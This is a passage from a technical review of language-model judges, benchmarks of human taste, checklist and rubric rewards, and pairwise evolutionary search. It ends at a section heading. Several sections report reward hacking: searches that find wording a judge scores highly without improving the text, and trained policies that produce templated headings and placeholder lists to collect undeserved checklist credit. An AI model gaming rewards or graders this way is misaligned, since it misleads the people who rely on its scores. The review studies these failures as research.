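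Quality-diversity search lets people leave quality to the judge, but they must still know how outputs should vary and write it down. When the researchers sorted stories by whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many stories concentrated on the hero and neglected how the two characters interacted. A writer would care about that interaction, but it wasn't part of the grid.

### What readers thought of the texts

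Unlike OptAgent's designers, Bradley and colleagues checked the final outputs with a gold evaluator. Six people, all co-authors or colleagues, read 140 texts without knowing which method had produced them. Two people read each text, giving 280 annotations. They rated its quality from 1 to 5 and labelled its kind, for example as romance, horror or neither.

The two readers of a text chose the same label 73% of the time, and the model agreed with a single reader equally often. When both readers agreed, the model matched them 82% of the time, and 95% of the time when their shared label wasn't neutral. The model could thus tell a happy ending from a tragic one about as well as a person could. But readers sorted the texts into three groups, while the grid had 20 cells, so their labels can't confirm that neighbouring cells held different kinds of story.

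The ratings were less favourable to the search. The last column shows the readers' own QD score, which is the sum of their quality ratings for the kinds they recognised in each set.

| Method | Readers' quality rating | Readers' QD score |
|---|---|---|
| Quality-diversity search | 3.90 | 0.772 |
| Fixed prompt | 4.13 | 0.767 |
| Shuffled prompt | 3.50 | 0.696 |
| Search with one fitness score | 3.53 | 0.650 |
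| Pool that keeps everything | 3.30 | 0.606 |

Each row covers only 15 texts, so the difference of 0.005 between the top two QD scores is too small to be meaningful. Readers gave their highest quality ratings to the fixed prompt, which involved no search. The judge had scored quality-diversity search clearly above that control, but readers did not confirm the lead.

Readers' ratings rose with the judge's score over most of its range, but between 0.995 and 1 the two were no longer correlated. Bradley and colleagues suspect reward hacking, in which the search finds wording that earns a high score without making the text better. The design of the score may also explain the result, since nearly every text passes at this level and the remaining differences reflect small changes in the model's confidence. A search that always keeps the higher-scoring text will still replace a 0.996 with a 0.998,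 although scores in this range don't predict readers' ratings.

The judge's score and the readers' ratings also disagreed when the researchers removed the hand-written examples and let the model write its own starting texts. The judge's QD score stayed within the margin of error, but the readers' quality rating fell from 3.90 to 2.23 and their QD score halved. The hand-written examples had evidently kept the search close to writing that people liked. There was a similar disagreement when the size of the writing model changed. Readers rated stories from a model with 70 billion parameters at 4.03, compared with 3.43 for the usual 13 billion, but the larger model's QD score was lower.

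Bradley and colleagues also tested a cruder judge, replacing the yes-or-no question with a measure of how close a text's meaning was to the phrase "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods". The search then produced texts that closely resembled the phrase. Readers rated them 1.7, compared with 3.2 for texts found using the language-model judge under the same settings.

### Reddit votes and trained annotators

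Six readers who knew the project can't show whether language models share the taste of readers in general. Two benchmarks from 2025 tested this on a much larger scale, using pairs of texts for which the human preference was known.

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) takes its preferences from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post stories in response to prompts and readers vote for the ones they like. The test set has 2,480 pairs of stories. Both stories in a pair have at least 10 votes, and the winner has a clear lead. The winner must also be the newer story, because older stories have had more time to collect votes. In 65% of the remaining pairs the winner was longer, so the researchers removed pairs until length no longer predicted the result. They used 43,827 earlier pairs to train reward models.

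Ying, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, built WritingPreferenceBench from texts by 20 language models. It has 1,200 pairs of texts in English and 600 in Chinese, and covers advertisements, speeches and product reviews as well as fiction and poetry. After eight hours of training, eleven annotators scored texts from 0 (unusable) to 3 (creative and fit to publish), with 2 for competent but predictable work. A pair was included if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better and the scores were at least one point apart.

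| | LitBench | WritingPreferenceBench |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the labels | Reddit votes on stories by people | Trained annotators' scores for texts by models |
| Prompted judges | 58% to 73% | 42% to 69%, average 53.9% |
| Scalar reward models | 78% (best) | 47% to 63%, average 52.7% |
| Generative reward models, verdict only | 78% | Not tested |
| Generative reward models, reasoning first | 72% | 50% to 82% |

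The best prompted judge on LitBench was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 73% accuracy. That figure may overstate how closely its judgments of quality match readers' taste, because Fein and colleagues tried several prompts for each family of models and kept the most accurate. Some of those prompts asked the judge to predict which story would get more votes on Reddit. A model could predict this well even if its own judgments of quality differed from those of Reddit users.

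The trained models had learned from the same forum that supplied the test, so their 78% score needed checking on stories from elsewhere. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used their scalar model to pick the best and worst of each set. Crowd workers preferred the story the model ranked highest 57% of the time and the one it ranked lowest 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance. The scalar model had therefore learned something that carried over to new stories, but it predicted readers' preferences only weakly, even though comparing the best of 64 with the worst should give the widest difference in quality that the model can find.

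Prompted judges did worse on WritingPreferenceBench. ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro did best in English at 69%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 42% in Chinese. Guessing on 600 pairs would rarely give a result that low, so o3's choices probably differed from the annotators' in a consistent way. Some judges may also have scored lower because of the wording of the question, in which Ying and colleagues told them to consider creativity, style and emotional resonance. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) tested OLMo 2, a family of open models, at several stages of training. The trained judges passed a basic competence check when asked which story was better, but all of them failed it when asked which was more creative. The base models passed with both questions.

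There are two reasons to be cautious about the data. Ying and colleagues describe their pairs as matched for length, yet the preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. The medians are closer, at 962 and 792, but a judge that favors long texts could still score higher because of the difference. The researchers also stress that accuracy varies widely between genres, from 18% to 82%. Both extremes occur in Chinese poetry, where nearly every percentage is a multiple of one eleventh. This suggests a sample of about 11 poems, in which two correct answers give 18% and nine give 82%.

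Neither benchmark records a reader choosing between two texts side by side. On Reddit, readers vote for stories they happen to see, and they may be rewarding a joke, a popular premise or a familiar author. Fein and colleagues also note that Reddit's users skew male and educated. WritingPreferenceBench's annotators read more carefully, but they apply a written standard that values originality over competence, so the benchmark partly tests whether a judge follows the same rubric. Reddit votes come closer to readers' unwritten preferences but are noisier.

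### Whether written reasoning helps

The benchmark results appear to conflict on whether reasoning helps a model judge writing. Ying and colleagues found that a generative reward model that reasons in writing before its verdict scored 81.8%, while scalar models averaged 52.7%, and they concluded that judging taste may require such reasoning. Fein and colleagues found that reasoning lowered the accuracy of generative reward models from 78% to 72%.

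The first comparison compares the best generative model, in its better language, with the average scalar model in both languages. All three generative models came from the RM-R1 family and reasoned in writing, but the other two scored 56.8% and 62.5% in English. The best scalar model scored 62.6%. Two of the RM-R1 models are the same size and differ by 25 points, which reasoning can't explain because both do it. The scalar models had also learned from different data, and one was built to judge mathematics. That model's English results are identical to those of a much larger scalar model in seven of eight genres, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error.

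The LitBench experiment is better controlled, since the models with and without reasoning learned from the same story pairs. But it tested only one way of learning to reason, which was imitating explanations written by GPT-4.1. As a judge, GPT-4.1 picked the right story only 70% of the time. An explanation can sound convincing without giving the reason readers liked a story, and a model that learns to produce such explanations may replace a correct initial judgment with a wrong one.

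Later work supports this reading. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained generative reward models in several ways from the same two base models and tested them on LitBench. All the reward models wrote a critique before choosing.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8% | 67.0% |
| Imitating human critiques | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Reward for the right verdict | 63.3% | 66.7% |
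| Reward for the right verdict and a sound critique | 65.7% | 69.6% |

Imitation lowered accuracy, as it had for Fein and colleagues. Part of this drop may come from the training data, because the human critiques came from a general dataset, while the models in the last two rows were also trained on LitBench's training pairs. Comparing those two rows with each other is therefore cleaner. When Li and colleagues rewarded critiques for covering the points that a human critic would raise, accuracy rose by 2 to 3 points. They also tested a 14-billion-parameter RM-R1 model, from the family that had led WritingPreferenceBench. It reached 65.1% on LitBench, below the scalar model UltraRM-13B (69.8%) and the best prompted judge (73%).

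Other results are mixed on whether generative reward models judge writing better than scalar ones. *UniCreative* (2026) reports 80.7% for a generative reward model that writes its own criteria before judging. The test set appears to be LitBench, since the comparison figures of 73.1% and about 78% match LitBench's. In *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied preferences, a leading scalar model scored 67.7% on writing tasks and a generative one 62.4%. For prompted judges, the two original benchmarks both suggest that reasoning helps little. Ying and colleagues found almost no correlation between a judge's reasoning ability and its accuracy, and on LitBench the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 71%, one point more than the ordinary DeepSeek-V3.

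Written reasoning thus improves judgments of taste by a few points when training rewards good reasons, but it can make them worse when a model only copies the form of an explanation. Learning from the right readers matters at least as much. Similarity to those readers may also explain why a reasoning model did so well on WritingPreferenceBench, because a judge that lists criteria and checks a text against them works much as the trained annotators did. Nobody has yet trained scalar and reasoning models on the annotators' own scores, which would test this explanation.

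### Stories by people and stories by models

*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) includes choices between a person's story and a model's, which the two benchmarks lack. In its test, the judge must pick the best of four stories, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. GPT-4o was right 66.3% of the time and the best existing scalar model 49.7%, and accuracy fell when the preferred story was by a person. The comparison favours prompted judges, because four language models first ranked the model-written stories and people then checked the rankings, ranking the stories themselves only where the models strongly disagreed.

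Xia and colleagues then trained a reward model on about 100,000 pairs of stories, and it reached 75.0%. In roughly 30,000 of those pairs, the preferred text was a person's story and the rejected text was a model's rewrite of it. The reward model may therefore have learned to recognise human writing as well as good writing. A second test avoids this problem because a language model wrote all the stories, 16 for each of about 100 premises, and people ranked them. People ranked the story picked by Xia and colleagues' reward model below those picked by other reward models in fewer than 30% of cases.

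*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports a strong preference for machine-written text. A language model's scores differed significantly from human ratings on all 11 aspects of creativity, although neither the model nor the human raters were told who had written each story. This preference could affect even a search like that of Bradley and colleagues, in which a language model writes every new candidate. Some candidates are more typical of machine writing than others, and a judge that favours them would push the search towards such text.

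Agreement with past human ratings doesn't rule out a bias of this kind. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people and a group of simulated judges compared stories by reasoning models with stories by similar models that don't reason. The researchers had tuned the judges to match earlier human ratings, reaching a correlation of 0.644. People gave 55.2% of their votes to the reasoning model's story, while the judges preferred it in 98.3% of pairs. Votes and pairs are different units, but if each vote independently had a 55.2% chance of going to the reasoning model, a majority of seven readers would still favour it in only about 61% of pairs. A search that used these judges for its fitness score would treat a slight preference as almost unanimous, and would discard nearly every story from the non-reasoning models, including those that some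 readers liked better.

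## Turning a vague wish into a checklist: MADE and checklist rewards

A judge that gives one verdict on a whole story has to use its own criteria for what makes a story good. A checklist specifies some of those criteria in advance. In *Evolution without an Oracle*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) use checklists to guide an evolutionary search in a system called MADE (Multi-Agent Decomposed Evolution). They argue that a judge's answers to specific questions, such as whether a chart has a title, will vary less from one call to the next than its answers to "Is this chart good?"

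### How MADE repairs a draft

MADE gives language models three roles. A decomposer splits the user's instruction into yes-or-no requirements. A creator writes a small population of candidate outputs. A judge marks each requirement as met (1) or not met (0) for each candidate, and writes feedback on what is missing. A candidate's fitness score is the share of requirements it meets. If the output is code for drawing a chart, MADE runs the code, discards any candidate that fails to run, and shows the judge the picture.

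The best candidates pass unchanged into the next generation, and the better half of the population become parents. The creator receives each parent along with the judge's feedback and writes a repaired version. This feedback is the main difference from the search in OptAgent, where the model that altered a query had no information about what was wrong with it. MADE stops after a fixed number of rounds, or earlier if a candidate meets every requirement.

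Suppose a user asks for a short, funny toast for her sister's wedding that tells how the sister met Tom. The decomposer might write five requirements:

1. The toast is under 200 words.
2. It addresses the sister.
3. It tells how she met Tom.
4. It contains a joke.
5. It ends by inviting the guests to drink.

The creator writes four drafts, and the judge marks them:

| Draft | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Fitness |
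|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

Drafts A and B become parents. The feedback on A is that it leaves out how the couple met, so the creator adds two sentences about that. The new draft meets all five requirements, and the search ends.

Every requirement counts equally, so a toast that leaves out how the couple met has the same fitness as one that runs to 205 words. Five requirements also allow only six different scores. A moving toast and a dull one can both score 1.0, and MADE will return whichever it finds first. One advantage is that MADE doesn't keep choosing between outputs based on tiny differences in the judge's confidence, as the search by Bradley and colleagues did with stories. But once an output meets every requirement, MADE has no way to look for a better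 one.

### Results on four benchmarks

Zhao and colleagues used the small model gpt-4.1-nano as the creator and the stronger gpt-4o as the judge. They ran three rounds of evolution with a population of four, and tested MADE on four benchmarks. The review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes DevAI as a set of 55 tasks in building AI software, with 365 requirements. InfoBench contains instructions with several constraints. BigGen covers nine abilities, such as planning and reasoning, and MatPlotBench compares charts with a reference image.

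| Benchmark and measure | Before evolution | After evolution |
|---|---|---|
| DevAI, requirements met | 48.5% | 61.9% |
| DevAI, tasks fully solved | 3.64% | 1.82% |
| InfoBench easy set, all constraints met | 87% | 98% |
| InfoBench hard set, all constraints met | 72% | 95% |
| BigGen, score from 1 to 5 | 4.28 | 4.90 |
| MatPlotBench, score from 0 to 100 | 46.20 | 59.85 |

"Before evolution" means the best of the first four candidates for DevAI and a single direct answer for the other benchmarks. The DevAI figure counts a requirement as met only if the program also meets the earlier requirements it depends on.

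The main claim about DevAI is that MADE improves by more than 50% on GPT-Pilot, the best of three existing systems for writing software, which met 39.9% of requirements. But MADE's first generation already met 48.5%, so about two-fifths of the lead existed before any evolution. MADE met more requirements over the rounds, but the number of tasks it fully solved fell from two to one, while GPT-Pilot solved three. These counts are too small to rank the systems, but they show that MADE mostly improved poor programs without completing them. A user who needs working software may get little from a program that meets six requirements out of seven.

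MADE's most impressive result is its higher pass rate on the hard set of InfoBench. The average answer became slightly shorter after evolution, going from 2,025 characters to 1,987, so longer answers don't explain the improvement.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the whole 13-point gain on DevAI to evolution. However, the cost per task rose from $0.07 to $0.28, and the same money would have paid for about 16 first drafts instead of four. As with OptAgent, the experiments lack a best-of-N baseline with an equal budget.

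Removing the written feedback and passing only the score to the creator lowered the MatPlotBench result from 59.85 to 54.30. The score alone therefore produced 8.1 points of the gain over the single direct answer, and the feedback produced another 5.6. This split is approximate because the direct answers came from gpt-4.1-mini, a different model from the creator described in the set-up.

No experiment removed the checklist. MADE's central idea is to split the instruction into requirements, and a comparison with a version in which the same judge rated each output as a whole would have shown whether splitting helps.

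### Who graded the results

On BigGen and MatPlotBench, the judge that guided the search also supplied the reported scores. A BigGen score of 4.90 therefore shows that MADE found answers that its own judge rated highly. MatPlotBench is a somewhat better test, because the final grade depends on how closely a chart matches a reference image, not on the checklist. For DevAI and InfoBench, Zhao and colleagues don't name a grader.

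It is also unclear whether the search used the same requirements as the grading. DevAI and InfoBench both come with their own lists of requirements. Zhao and colleagues describe a decomposer that writes a list from the instruction, but they also call the list "pre-defined" and never state that it differs from the benchmark's. If the two lists were the same, the creator received feedback on the items that decided its grade, while the direct answer was produced without that feedback. A pass rate of 95% would then show that a model can repair faults once they are listed, but not that the decomposer can identify which requirements to list.

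MADE keeps its best candidates and stops when one meets every requirement, so a program that passed every check in the first generation should have been the final answer. Yet the number of solved DevAI tasks fell, so unless the two figures come from separate runs, at least one verdict in the search must have differed from the final grade. The search and the final grading may have used different checklists or different graders, or the same judge may have given a different answer the second time.

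Human experts have graded the three systems that Zhao and colleagues used as baselines. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024), which introduced DevAI, reports that experts found two of them, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands, to meet 29.0% and 28.7% of requirements. In the MADE results, the figures are 39.9% and 26.5%. The experts rated the two systems almost equal, but the later grading put them 13 points apart, a difference as large as MADE's whole gain from evolution. Separate runs could explain some of this, but so could an unreliable judge. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* puts the usual agreement between a plain language-model judge and human graders at 60% to 70%.

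Zhao and colleagues defend their judge by testing its consistency. They had it score charts repeatedly at a high temperature, and again after adding noise to the images, and report intraclass correlations of 0.895 and 0.933. This statistic is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between charts rather than between repeated scores of the same chart, so 1 means the judge gave each chart the same score every time. The judge was consistent, at least on the charts tested, which their significance figures imply numbered about 15.

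Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, as the position bias of Qwen 3 8B showed. A judge that accepted any text above a chart as a title could still reach a correlation of 1. Only a comparison with people's marks would reveal the mistake, and the MADE experiments don't include one.

### A checklist as a training reward

Work on training provides the missing comparison, with and without a checklist. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) created checklists for 130,000 instructions that people had given to chatbots. MADE's decomposer receives only the instruction, so its list may do little more than restate it. Viswanathan and colleagues instead had small models write responses of varying quality first, then asked the 72-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to list the ways a response could fail. The model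 also gave each item an importance weight from 0 to 100.

To train a smaller model, they sampled two responses to each instruction. The large model scored each response from 0 to 100 on every item, and they averaged 25 such scores to reduce noise. A short program also checked some items, such as whether a text contains a certain word, and they averaged its result, 0 or 100, with the large model's score. The reward for the response was the weighted average over all items. In the wedding example, giving "tells how she met Tom" a weight of 100 and the other four items 50 each would lower draft A's score from 0.8 to 200/300, or 0.67.

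They kept the 40% of pairs whose responses differed most on at least one item, and marked the higher-scoring response as chosen and the other as rejected. They then trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes chosen responses more probable relative to rejected ones and needs no separate reward model during training. For comparison, they used other judges to label the responses as chosen or rejected: two public reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and the same 72-billion-parameter judge without a checklist.

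| Source of the choices | IFEval | InfoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Skywork | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

Training on the judge's checklist scores improved the model on all five benchmarks, while training on its overall ratings made it worse on all of them. The large judge's general ability therefore can't explain the result. The checking programs explain only part of it, since the FollowBench score without them was still 73.8. In one example, the judge without a checklist gave 100 points to both a correct Spanish translation and a response that broke down into fragments of several languages. With the checklist, it gave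 the translation 95.2 and the other response 0.

The results against reward models are more mixed than the paper's title suggests. The checklist won on IFEval, InfoBench and FollowBench, which measure whether a response meets constraints stated in the instruction. The reward model Skywork won on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, where a language model compares whole answers to ordinary requests with another model's answers and picks the better one. Skywork's lead on AlpacaEval was 8.6 points, or 4.4 after a correction for length, so longer answers account for about half of it.

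Skywork and ArmoRM were also better at predicting which of two answers people prefer. On RewardBench, checklist scores identified the preferred answer in 90.0% of ordinary chat pairs and 88.5% of reasoning pairs, compared with 96.9% and 97.3% for ArmoRM. The checklist beat ArmoRM only on difficult chat pairs, where Skywork beat both. The evidence supports using checklists when a user has said what she wants, and reward models when the answer depends on preferences she hasn't stated.

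How the checklist is written matters too. When Viswanathan and colleagues used lists written from the instruction alone, as MADE does, the FollowBench score fell from 75.3 to 72.8, though the InfoBench score was unaffected. Checklists are also slow to apply. Scoring the responses took about four days on eight high-end processors, while training took about three hours. Using five scores per item instead of 25 would have cut scoring time by 55%, but made the gains on FollowBench less reliable.

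### Adding up the items or reading them together

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used checklists as rewards for reinforcement learning in medicine and science. Language models wrote 7 to 20 items per question, usually from a reference answer, and classed each item as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The policy wrote 16 responses to each question.

The researchers tried two ways of turning the items into a reward. The first takes a weighted share, with weights of 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoided pitfalls:

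reward = sum of the weights of the items met / sum of all weights

A medical example shows how checklist rewards can go wrong. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate a patient should receive over four hours, and the reference answer is about 150 milliequivalents. The checklist has two essential items, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, for a total weight of 5.3. A response that recommended twice the correct dose but met every other item would lose 1.0 and score 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. A response that gave the correct dose but omitted the calculation steps, the patient's data and the optional remark would score only 3.6/5.3, or 0.68, so training would favour the response with the dangerous dose.

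In the second method, the judge reads the whole list and then gives a single rating from 1 to 10. This worked better overall. A judge that reads the items together can treat a wrong dose as disqualifying, although nobody can trace exactly how it reached its rating. The results below all use the second method and come from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians.

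| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 10, no checklist | 23.9% |
| Rating by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Checklist written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Checklist written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Checklist written by people | 34.8% |

The third row is the most relevant to matters of taste, because a wedding toast has no reference answer. Even there, the checklist scored 8 points higher than a plain rating. But HealthBench grades responses against a checklist, which may favour models trained with one, and in the main experiments gpt-4o-mini was both the training judge and the grader. Multiple-choice science questions are a more independent test because they have definite answers, and on these, checklist training beat plain ratings by up to 7% in relative terms. Gunjal and colleagues didn't compare their method with a trained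 reward model.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes research in which a mixture of checklist rewards and rewards for checkable answers outperformed either kind alone.

### Ticks for requirements that were not met

All of these rewards depend on the judge marking the items correctly. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared several judges with a panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The panel agreed with medical and scientific experts about as well as human graders agree with each other. The table shows each kind of error as a share of all verdicts, on responses written before any checklist training.

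| Judge | Medicine: wrongly credited | Medicine: wrongly denied | Science: wrongly credited | Science: wrongly denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

All three judges gave too much credit more often than too little, and this over-crediting does more damage than the opposite error. In MADE, wrongly marking a requirement as unmet leads to an unnecessary repair, but wrongly marking one as met removes it from the feedback, so the creator isn't told to fix it. Suppose a judge wrongly credits one unmet requirement in five, and ten toasts meet every requirement except telling how the couple met. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one toast gets full marks is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. The search would then stop and return a toast without that story.

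Mahmoud and colleagues sorted more than 53,000 cases of over-crediting into three types of similar size. In 36% of cases, the judge accepted a response that met only part of a compound requirement. If a toast must tell how and where the couple met, the judge would accept "they met at university friends' parties", which doesn't say where. In 35%, it gave credit for something the response only implied, as if a toast to a long marriage counted as an invitation to drink. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related point instead of the required one, such as the story of the engagement instead of the first meeting. The stronger judge made about one-seventh as many of these errors, but in nearly the same proportions.

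Training made the problem worse when the judge was weak. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often all three panel members rejected the credit a policy had just begun to receive for an item. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it showed no upward trend, staying between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, so some of the reward in their experiments was probably undeserved.

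Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found even more one-sided errors in *Rubric Dropout*. They also trained with GPT-4o-mini and checked its verdicts with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Late in ordinary training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit for between 37% and 58% of all items, depending on the subject and the size of the policy. When checked at the end of the main training period, it wrongly denied credit for no more than 3.1%. Responses had turned into templates of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfied items about structure but added little content.

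The remedy is to leave out a random 30% to 50% of the items at each training step, using the same remaining items for every response to a given question. A template that satisfies one generic item then earns a reward only some of the time. For the largest policy, leaving out half of the items reduced the share of wrongly credited items from 37.3% to 29.5% in science, but only from 40.4% to 37.2% in medicine. This requires no extra resources, but most of the over-crediting remains.

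A better-written checklist might also help the judge. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, revised a rubric automatically until a judge's verdicts matched the known outcomes of software agents' tasks. On new customer-service tasks, the share of failures that the judge passed fell from 17.3% to 11.5%. They describe the reduction as roughly half, but it is one-third and rests on only three tasks. The method also needs known outcomes, which a database can supply for customer-service tasks but which are not available for a task like writing a wedding toast.

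### Preferences missing from the list

Even a perfect judge would reward only what is on the list. The sister in the example may dislike being teased about her cooking, and may not think to mention it until she hears the joke. Three of MADE's benchmarks, DevAI, InfoBench and MatPlotBench, have a milder form of this limitation because they test whether an output matches something a person has already specified. Zhao and colleagues describe their aim as optimising "describable qualities". Those include much of what people want from software or charts, but people may be unable to describe a latent preference.

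Mahmoud and colleagues measured what can happen to qualities that a checklist leaves out. They had the panel compare responses from the original model with those from the medical policy trained with the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Panel members preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the checklist, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

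The checklists' contents suggest a reason. Items that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while items that require a response to be true or to leave something out carried 8.6%. A writer can list the facts an answer should include, but not every way it might mislead or bore its reader. During training, the share of satisfied items rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell slightly for the second. Responses grew longer and contained more false claims.

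This result shows that the checklist omitted qualities that affect the same models' judgments when they judge freely, but not that people would agree with those judgments. The largest loss was in conciseness, and Lukassen and colleagues found that judges from 2026 penalise padding, perhaps more than some readers would. Each configuration also had only one training run.

The obvious fix is to add prohibitions to the list, but this may not be easy. Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfall items from their medical checklists and the score stayed at 37.2%. They suspect that a model is poor at predicting which mistakes another model will make. Viswanathan and colleagues noticed that their policy sometimes described a response in outline instead of writing it, so they added a broad item to every checklist, requiring the response to address the request directly, stay on topic and use a suitable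 tone. Such an item can catch faults that nobody predicted, but it requires the kind of general opinion from the judge that the checklist was meant to replace. Similarly, "The toast is moving" belongs on the checklist for a wedding toast, but the judge would have to decide what moves the guests.

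## Choosing between pairs: Duel-Evolve and tournaments of candidates

A judge that can't rate how moving a wedding toast is may still be able to pick the more moving of two toasts. *Duel-Evolve* (Karlekar, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) builds an evolutionary search on such comparisons. One language model both writes the candidates and compares them in pairs, and a statistical model combines the results into a fitness score for each candidate.

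### Reasons for comparing

Pointwise scores can leave many ties, since most competent toasts might get a 7 or an 8. A pairwise judge, by contrast, only has to find a difference between two texts. Karlekar and colleagues argue that a model's ratings of its own answers are often poorly calibrated and inconsistent with each other, and that its choices between pairs are usually more stable.

This argument is plausible, but few who rely on it have tested it. Karlekar and colleagues cite earlier research to support it, and so do Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025) in *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, which also uses pairs. Neither group ran its own search with scores instead of comparisons. Benomar and colleagues tested both formats in their Amazon simulations and found that the benefit of side-by-side ratings depended on the model.

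Pairwise comparison also creates two problems. A verdict on toasts A and B gives no direct information about toast C, and the verdict may be wrong, so the search has to combine many unreliable verdicts into one ranking. The number of pairs also grows much faster than the number of candidates, reaching 19,900 for a pool of 200, so the search has to select which pairs the judge should compare.

Researchers have studied problems of this kind since 2009 as "dueling bandits". In the ordinary bandit problem, a gambler must find the best of several slot machines with unknown payouts without wasting plays on the others. In the dueling version, she plays two machines at a time and learns only which did better. Here, each candidate output is a machine, and each paired play is a call to the judge.

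### Turning verdicts into utilities

In Duel-Evolve, the model judges each pair twice, once in each order, and the search keeps the verdict only if the same candidate wins both times. Suppose a judge picks the better of two toasts 80% of the time when that toast comes first, but only 50% of the time when it comes second. If the two calls are independent, the better toast wins both with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, and the worse toast wins both with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. The search drops the other half of the pairs. Of the verdicts it keeps, 80% are right, compared with 65% for a single call in random order.

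In this example, it takes four calls on average to get each verdict that is kept. Dropping the inconsistent verdicts also discards some information, since a verdict that changes with the order of the candidates may indicate that they are equally good. The dropped verdicts don't update the estimates, so the search may choose the same pair again.

Each candidate has a hidden utility θ, which takes the place of the score r in the Bradley-Terry formula. Karlekar and colleagues look for the utilities that maximise

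Σ log sigmoid(θ_winner − θ_loser) − Σ θ² / (2 × prior variance)

where the first sum runs over all the verdicts and the second over all the candidates. The first sum is larger when the utilities make the recorded verdicts more probable, as in the training of a scalar reward model. But a reward model learns to compute a score for any text, whereas these utilities belong only to particular candidates. A new toast has to take part in comparisons before the search knows anything about it.

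The second sum makes the method Bayesian. It represents the prior belief that each utility comes from a normal distribution centred on zero, so moving an estimate further from zero takes more evidence. The fit also gives each utility a variance, which measures how uncertain the estimate is.

A pool of two candidates shows how this works. Suppose the prior variance is 1 and A has beaten B in all n of their comparisons. By symmetry, A has some utility u and B has −u, so the expression to maximise is n · log sigmoid(2u) − u². Setting its derivative to zero gives

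u = n · sigmoid(−2u).

For one win, the solution is u = 0.34. Karlekar and colleagues estimate the variance with a Laplace approximation, which replaces the true distribution with a normal one that has the same curvature at its peak. They ignore correlations between candidates. Each utility then has variance 1 / (1 + n · q · (1 − q)), where q is the fitted probability that A beats B.

| Comparisons | Utility of A | Utility of B | Variance of each | Predicted chance that A wins again |
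|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| A wins once | 0.34 | −0.34 | 0.82 | 66% |
| A wins three times | 0.65 | −0.65 | 0.66 | 78% |

The estimate changes gradually for two reasons. Without the prior, a single win would push the utilities infinitely far apart, because a larger gap always makes the recorded win more probable. The prior prevents this by making large utilities less probable. Each further win also changes the estimate less, because the model already gave that win a higher probability. After two wins, for example, it gives A a 74% chance of winning the third comparison. Gradual changes are useful when the judge is unreliable, because a candidate that wins once by luck gets only a small advantage.

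Pooling the verdicts also lets the search rank candidates that the judge has not compared directly. If A has beaten B and B has beaten C, the fitted ranking places A above C without another call to the judge.

### Choosing pairs and parents

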